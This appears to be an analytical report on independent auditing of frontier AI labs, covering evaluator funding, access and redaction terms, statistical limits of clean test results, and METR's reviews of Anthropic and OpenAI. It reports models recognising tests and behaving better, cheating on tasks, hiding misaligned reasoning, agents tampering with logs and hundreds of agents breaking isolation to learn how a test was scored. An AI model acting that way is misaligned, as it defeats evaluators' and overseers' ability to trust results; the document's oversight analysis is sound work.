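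A contract could protect the auditor's independence by running for a fixed term and barring the developer from ending it early because of a finding. If the term weren't renewable, the auditor would have no next contract to protect. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, as listed companies in the United Kingdom must do with their auditors, although each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. They also propose a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for developers that retaliate. But without a law, the developer can still refuse to sign another contract with anyone, and Gyges' complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes remains largely true.

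### How evaluators pay for their work

METR has the strictest public policy on payment among the prominent evaluators. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, it can't take donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. It was not paid for its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Its money comes mainly from donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

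METR has grown quickly on this money. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the second figure to get an annual rate of $142 million, which assumes that the next six months will bring as much in new commitments as the last six.

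AI companies support METR in kind. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement by METR, said that they had provided compute credits for evaluation research. METR now reports receiving "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, and says it uses them for engineering and research as well as evaluations. Free use of a model to test it creates little conflict of interest. Tokens for everyday engineering are closer to a subsidy, because METR would have to replace them if a company withdrew them. METR could fix this by paying for those tokens, or it could at least publish their value and who supplies them.

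Critics also question the source of METR's donations. Protos reports a claim by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that METR depends on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. Bass says the Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic bodies that support METR, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving says they did not go to that organisation. Neither body appears on METR's public list of supporters, which is incomplete.

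Even if Bass were right about every link, METR would own no Anthropic shares, and a donor's interest is a weaker pressure than a client's threat to leave. METR has also published unwelcome findings. In March 2026 one of its staff reported several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. But in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on Bass. He finds a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how the public would react if oil companies had the same connections to the groups that inspected them. Evaluators could address part of this concern by listing every large donor and any stake that donor holds in an AI company. He says AEF-1 does not require this disclosure.

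For-profit firms face other pressures. Goodfire will use its own commercial platform in its work at OpenAI, so the assessment also lets it show the product to a very large potential customer. Firms like this can raise capital and grow without waiting for donations, but they have to please investors, and many of their most likely customers are the companies they assess.

### The letter of September 2026

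On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind AEF-1, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. The heads of frontier companies had called for such evaluators days earlier. More than 200 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

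The letter's first condition is independence. Frontier companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with their evaluators, and no payment may depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The letter also asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree. A developer would find it harder to steer several teams than one, and readers could notice if one team was consistently milder than the rest.

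Other conditions cover transparency and the same level of access as senior staff. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

Several of the letter's signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain if companies had to admit more evaluators. Their reasoning therefore deserves checking, though most of the conditions would bind evaluators too. A larger weakness is that the letter is voluntary and does not say who should pay. A company could choose its evaluator, pay a flat fee and hire a more lenient one the next year without breaking the rule on payment, though this would be hard to reconcile with the protection against retaliation. California has begun to write independence rules into law.

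### Who should pay

Having AI companies pay their own auditors is the easiest system to start, because the companies have the money and need the audits. It can also grow as fast as they do. But the same system failed in Gujarat's pollution audits and in credit rating, and disclosure alone would not have fixed either, because everyone already knew who was paying.

Philanthropy frees auditors from depending on their clients for money, and it has allowed METR to work without fees. But Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry of assessors. Donors can lose interest, and they tend to fund work on the risks that worry them most, so a foundation concerned with human extinction may leave discrimination and emotional dependence unexamined.

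A government can pay for audits from taxes and doesn't need a developer's goodwill. However, its budget may change after an election, and if it wants its own companies to win a technological race, it has a reason to prefer mild findings. METR's contract with the European AI Office suggests a more limited arrangement, in which the state buys expertise from an outside body that also has other funders.

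Developers could pay into a pooled fund, with an independent body hiring the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, which they say is about what the average company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, pays its auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, would have governments pay in as well. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

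For such a fund, Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and supply the first money. But the Forum belongs to the developers, who share an interest in lenient auditors even though they compete with each other. A voluntary contributor can also leave after a bad report. Scholl also objects that assigning auditors at random removes the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The second year in Gujarat suggests an answer, because auditors there earned more for being accurate. A fund could similarly keep auditors on its list according to how well their findings held up under back-checks, so that they competed on accuracy rather than for the client's approval.

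The pooled fund looks like the best of these options, provided that developers must contribute and have no vote on who gets the work. Their money does less harm when they can't decide who receives it. Until such a fund exists, philanthropy is probably a safer way than client fees to pay for judgements about severe risks, where back-checks are weakest. Client fees are more tolerable for routine checks that a second auditor can cheaply repeat.

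## Agreeing on access, confidentiality and publication

A frontier developer owns the models, the records and the building. Unless a law gives auditors a right of entry, they see only what the developer agrees to show them and publish only what their contract allows. Before work starts, the two sides therefore need to agree which versions of the model the auditor can use and how, which documents it can read, which staff it can question, how long it has, how it must protect what it learns, and who has the final say over the public report. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms detailed enough to compare.

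### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full argument about what access auditors need. Black-box access only lets an auditor send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal computations and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. The paper argues that black-box tests can miss serious faults and often can't explain the ones they find.

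In the earlier example of a developer that claims its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, an assessor who can only send queries may see nothing but refusals. The model may lack the knowledge, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the assessor may not have found the right wording. Switching off the filters rules out the second explanation.

The model may also have noticed that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. Apollo Research says a main way to detect this is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Developers often hide the full reasoning from ordinary users, so an assessor has to ask for it. Apollo expects more capable models to conceal such suspicions better, which would make reading the reasoning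 less useful.

A little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and leave its knowledge intact, which reveals knowledge that the refusals had hidden. If the fine-tuned model then gives real help with a pathogen, the original model had the knowledge but refused to provide it, and someone who stole the weights could do the same fine-tuning. ARC could not run this check when it tested GPT-4.

An assessor with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would shift the model's answer and search directly for an attack that works, while a black-box red-teamer has to guess. They can also look inside the model for signs that it is concealing something, although the methods for this are still immature.

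Evaluators can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, to see how its behaviour changed. If a model deceived its testers halfway through training but stopped before the end, the checkpoints would show when the deception disappeared. Training records might help to show whether the model had lost the tendency or only learned to hide it. METR wants to investigate this question, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes an analysis of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, who says that outsiders also need training data to establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown.

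For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Existing documents are useful because nobody wrote them with the reviewer in mind. Written answers can be more precise, but the company has had time to choose its words. In an interview, the assessor can follow up on a hesitation or an unexpected remark. A biologist on the developer's staff might mention an abandoned trial that the assessor would never have known to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help assessors find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

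### Time and security duties

A small team can receive more material than it has time to review. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the six METR researchers inside Anthropic would spend most of their capacity keeping up with risk reviews, incident reports and test results. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and problems in other areas go unnoticed.

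OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This narrower scope makes the workload manageable, as six people may well be able to examine four claims properly in four months. But if they find a suspicious log entry that points to another model or an earlier month, they may have no right to investigate further.

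Developers also need to know that an assessor can keep secrets. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies fear evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. METR has worked with several competing developers, so it has to keep their information separate within its own systems and protect it from outsiders. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a platform that lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. For most services, staff must log in from preapproved devices with a method designed to resist phishing, and an allowlist restricts which programs can run on METR's computers.

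These precautions address a practical risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and later systematically probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information.

A developer can reduce the risk of leaks further by keeping the evidence on its own premises. During the pilot at OpenAI in July and August, the researchers from METR and Redwood worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Anthropic has also issued laptops to METR's team. But a company may be able to see what an assessor opens on a company laptop, and an assessor who leaves without copies will find it hard to defend a disputed finding. The contract should therefore specify who can read the assessor's working notes and how long the company must preserve the evidence.

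### What the developer withholds and what it redacts

A developer can withhold information from the assessor, or share it and then redact it from the public report. Withholding does more damage because the assessor may reach a wrong conclusion without knowing it. After a redaction, the assessor's judgement still rests on the full evidence, though readers have to take more of that judgement on trust.

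Anthropic's terms with METR limit both access and publication. METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to Reuters. Anthropic can also require METR to remove information from its reports that falls into narrow categories set in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* conflates the two limits by giving the three excluded subjects as the redaction categories.

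Model architecture is the most debatable of the exclusions. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning internally and less in readable text. That would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading the text, and an assessor who didn't know about the design could be slow to work out why.

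OpenAI can also withhold some information from Apollo. It has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, but Apollo can hardly check this, since it can't see what OpenAI has withheld. TecnoAndroid reports that, for this reason, Apollo wants the same access as an employee, including records that would still be useful if a developer tried to hide something.

An assessor needs, at minimum, the right to say that redactions happened. METR and Redwood did not have this right during the summer pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI removed from it. By October METR had better terms at Anthropic, where it can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal the missing information. If the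 two disagree, the redaction stands and METR can only object. At OpenAI, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them, according to its statement in Mowshowitz. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Some redactions do little harm. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't confirm this, but they at least know what kind of material is missing.

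A report without redactions can still leave out a lot of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on in that section of the company's February risk report. Yet the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had summarised but not published, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. An assessor's contract should cover such evidence too, because otherwise a company could avoid redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report.

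### Apollo's attestation rule

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation or look for the gap in the monitoring logs. If OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account and the logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo can't publish that account. It can report only that OpenAI declined to give an attestation and that this weakens one of Apollo's conclusions.

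The rule has some merit, because an engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a chance remark does not. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important facts in writing. But they normally use such statements to support other evidence, and they can still report what they have learned if a manager refuses to sign. Apollo's rule gives OpenAI much more control over testimony that nobody can corroborate, which is often the most important kind when a company has kept poor records. A request for attestation could also reveal who had talked.

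OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Assessors approached by an employee who is not on the list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Employees therefore can't use this channel to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list, and that assessors have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

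METR takes the opposite approach in its proposal of 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff. Except on the three excluded subjects, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

### The announced terms compared

In a post of 16 November, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised its assessors "deep access" based on what each evaluation needs. This can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. The table compares the agreements with METR's proposal and Anthropic's three tiers of access.

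| Arrangement | What the assessor may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal to developers | Evidence about internal incidents, control of internal agents and the speed-up of AI research; private staff interviews | Timely assessments that disclose redactions and limits on access |
| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
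| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than at the lowest tier | Findings without prior approval, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge |
| Anthropic's highest tier (six METR staff) | Internal systems, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records relevant to four claims; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions and the attestation rule |
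| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, model transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's alignment evaluations of models after training | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

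METR has a much broader brief at Anthropic than any assessor has at OpenAI, since it can report on the company's practices as well as its models. At OpenAI it would set its own priorities, but only within one run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI said a second METR assessment, of its monitoring, was only preliminarily agreed. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and the description supports him, since Goodfire is to help OpenAI debug and align its models. That work is useful, but it is closer to extra help than to an independent check.

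Anthropic decides which organisations move up its tiers, and METR is still the only one in the highest tier. Anthropic can stop publication entirely in the lowest tier, so an evaluator's silence at that level doesn't mean it found no problems.

### Disputes over the September pledges

Both sets of terms followed promises made in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". The White House Accord at the end of the month called for much less.

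The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The terms Anthropic announced days later support this account at the highest tier, where it gave up any veto over METR's findings.

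OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Von Arx said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord but left out Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz read as a sign of retreat. But he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this.

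OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for the claims they were assessing. In September, Anthropic also said that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, according to CNBC.

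Standards are lacking, and "employee-like" is a loose term because large companies also restrict what their own employees can open. But an ordinary employee can talk to a colleague without asking the company first and can read at least some internal messages. By that modest test, Apollo's terms fall short of what Altman promised, while METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer. OpenAI may fairly call its agreements a first phase, but it hasn't said when employee-like access will follow.

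The dispute is sharper because OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn who had all worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Of the three, he and Mikita Balesni blame their dismissals on their contacts with evaluators, while OpenAI cites its rules on sensitive information. The company says it remains committed to embedding external assessors, but in November Korbak accused it of quietly walking back Altman's promise.

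Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the two accounts may partly describe the same events. An employee who tells an evaluator too much may well have broken a rule on sensitive information, so staff need to know what they are allowed to say before they speak. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. A contract between developer and assessor can reduce this fear by listing the subjects that staff must not discuss and barring the company from punishing them for discussing anything else. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team as colleagues, with three named exceptions, goes some way towards this.

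### The comparison with bank examiners

According to Infobae, Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public. The daily work is similar. An examiner in the building can follow a problem as it develops and doesn't have to depend on a company's annual account.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. American law entitles federal examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. If the examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. METR can't compel Anthropic to produce a document or delay a training run. The law also lets a bank show privileged documents to its regulator without losing the right to keep them from others. Anthropic has no such protection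 if it shows privileged documents to METR, so it has a legitimate reason to withhold them, but METR still sees less than a bank examiner would.

Krell objects to the comparison because of scale. He says large banks have teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while METR has six people. He would treat their findings as results from a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether it admits more evaluators as its models become more capable.

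METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can publish what it finds. Bank examination reports are confidential, and the public has to trust the regulator to act on them. METR also needs to publish, because its influence depends on how customers, legislators and other readers respond. Publication terms therefore matter more for METR than for a regulator, and a heavily redacted report would leave it with little influence.

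For now, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't refuse its examiners access. A legal duty to admit auditors would reduce this difference. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028.

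## Gathering evidence and wording the conclusion

An auditor with good access still has to judge how strong the evidence from model tests, company records and staff interviews is. Tests can miss rare failures, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Records tend to cover what is easy to count, and employees can be sincerely mistaken about their own work. METR has run into all of these problems in its assessments of frontier developers.

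### What a clean test result allows

Suppose an auditor gives a model 300 chances to disable the software that monitors it, and the model never does. If the model disables the software at a fixed rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. For a rate of 1 percent, that is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Any higher rate would make 300 clean runs even less likely, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this bound.

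The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this test can't show that. If it is 1 percent, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The auditor would need about 3 million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, and that many runs is not feasible when each one is a long task for an AI agent.

Even the 1 percent figure depends on the runs being independent. An auditor might write ten scenarios and run thirty slightly reworded copies of each. If the rewording never affects whether the model fails, the auditor has effectively run only ten tests, and the upper bound rises to about 26 percent. The scenarios also need to resemble real use, because passing easy cases doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate for hard ones.

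The bound doesn't hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, because the runs then show how it behaves under test, not in use. If it recognised 285 of the 300 runs and behaved well in those for that reason, only the other 15 would be informative. Fifteen clean runs give an upper bound of about 18 percent, and the auditor wouldn't know which 15 they were. If the model recognised every run, the runs would give no bound on its behaviour in use, however many the auditor added.

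METR's main worry about Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4 was that the model might have recognised them as tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR argues that Anthropic overstated how far it could rule out an effect on the results. Anthropic had relied partly on the model's inability to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test may be a simple task, which the model could learn through reinforcement learning and do without writing anything down, so its chain of thought would reveal nothing. METR recommended measuring how well a model can tell tests from real use, including after fine-tuning it to do so. An auditor would then at least know how much to discount a clean result.

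### How one scoring choice changes a result

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR has the model attempt tasks of many lengths and finds the length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent.

On 26 June 2026, according to METR's *Updates* list, METR published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before that model's release. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

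A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly, so the resulting low figure may be too reassuring for someone worried about dangerous abilities. Counting cheating as success gives a high figure, which is closer to a measure of how well the model gets a passing score by any means. If the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks, leaving those runs out makes the remaining set easier than the full one. Two auditors who each published only one of the three figures could make the same model's capability look more than twenty times different. The cheating is itself a finding, since it concerns whether the model does what people ask.

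Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain even when the model doesn't cheat. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. The method needs some tasks that are too hard for the model, and when few are left, a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR also has limited capacity, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure some models late or not at all.

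On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, so its score on that work may be a poor guide to how well it does work that an expert has to judge. Expert judgement is slower and less consistent than an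 automatic check, which makes these broader tests harder to repeat in an audit.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He relies mainly on company data such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that in October agents succeeded on their own in 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures don't refute METR's measurements, because they are OpenAI's own estimates and real assignments come with vaguer instructions than benchmark tasks. But they suggest an auditor should not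 read a time horizon of 11 hours as a 50 percent chance of finishing any 11-hour job.

### How records mislead

Company records show what happened outside the test, but only what somebody chose to record. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This doesn't show that its research went eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the job, as METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out. He still infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer or worse. The count of merged code is accurate, but an auditor can only estimate research progress from it by making assumptions about how the two are related.

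Gaps in records are just as easy to misread. A developer may say it found no worrying incidents when its staff never looked for them or had nowhere to report them. In its 2025 review, METR told Anthropic that such claims would be more convincing if the company put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and shared them with reviewers. METR also suggested testing the company's monitors on models with deliberately planted faults, or on incidents people had already identified. If a monitor misses half of the known incidents, a lack of alerts is much weaker evidence that no others occurred.

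AI agents could also tamper with the records. METR warned in October 2026 that systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wanted developers to protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure. An auditor should find out whether the agents under investigation could write to the logs and, if so, look for a copy the agents couldn't reach.

### How interviews and surveys mislead

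Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, but they are a poor way to measure effects, as METR learned from a randomised trial in early 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 of their own tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date. The developers' mistake still shows that people can misjudge an effect even when they have just done the work and have no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

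Wording also matters because a company could quote the higher of two figures without saying anything false. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median reported change in speed was 3 times, while the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the measure. METR had expected this difference, since people may use the tools to do many low-value tasks quickly. It also saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of both answers.

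Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as part of its case about automated research and development. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. These criticisms concern Anthropic's argument, and the risk could still be low even if they are all correct.

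The three kinds of evidence are most useful when an auditor can check one against another. If engineers say that AI has tripled their output, release dates and test scores should show some of the gain. If a company says it never trained a model to hide its reasoning, the training records and the accounts of the people who ran the training should be consistent with that claim.

### The review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report

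METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report used this kind of cross-checking, though only on a small scale. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The report covered nine ways this might happen, including poisoning the training data of later models, planting hidden weaknesses in code and influencing decisions within major governments. It also claimed more generally that the models were unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing them, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

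The official review began on 20 August and ended on 28 October with a published document. METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by an Anthropic team and sample data from earlier alignment tests. For each major claim, it judged whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, using "critical" only for those likely to change the main conclusion. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them, and the final review listed 9 minor issues, 3 significant ones and no critical ones.

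METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions on which its judgement depended. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a dangerous ability, and another was that the model had never tried to make its test results misleading. METR had first used such a checklist earlier that year in its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers raised METR's confidence in the measurements, but Anthropic's answers are not public.

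In one of those answers, Anthropic indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on what Opus 4 wrote in its chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who accepted it would have trusted the model's written reasoning too much.

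To look for misstatements, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account didn't differ substantially from the checklist. That interview could have exposed a contradiction, but the fact that it didn't adds very little confidence in the company's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4.

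METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue misaligned goals almost by instinct, without reasoning about them in writing. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. It was also unimpressed by trials in which human and AI auditors had found faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle one.

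Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication, and it made no changes. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The result is therefore better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about anything Anthropic might have wanted to hide.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the four-company assessment

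In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted copy and other materials. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR (2026) published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of the version it received on 3 March, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

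Publishing two reviews solves a problem that arises when a company rewrites its argument after the reviewer has read it. Readers may apply an endorsement of the old text to the new one, or unfairly hold the company to an objection it has already met. Anthropic still chose the subject, since METR was reviewing the company's argument about one model.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, rather than for single models, and then combine the results into a public judgement on the industry. METR would use capability tests, real-world effects, extrapolation and information it requested from the companies. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 and was published on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

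Assessing four companies together lets METR put the same questions to each and notice an unusually weak answer. But the companies still decide how fully to answer, so a developer that discloses its problems may look worse than one that doesn't. An industry-wide verdict can also hide the weakest company unless the report lists which findings apply to which developer. And the evidence ages quickly. METR's assessment period had ended more than three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

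### The Hugging Face inquiry

After the attack, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. The inquiry started from an actual event, unlike a company's risk report, which is a prediction. On 28 July, METR had published a post on the questions outside investigators should answer after an incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. It published its report on the attack on 26 August.

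The investigators worked mainly from the agents' records. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had communicated on a large scale. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

The agents' motive matters more than the count for preventing a repeat. If they were pursuing a better score, similar training might produce similar behaviour in tests unrelated to computer security. But investigators have to infer a motive from what an agent wrote and did, and its written reasoning may be incomplete, so METR was right to write "seemed". The investigators also had little chance to test other explanations in their six days on site.

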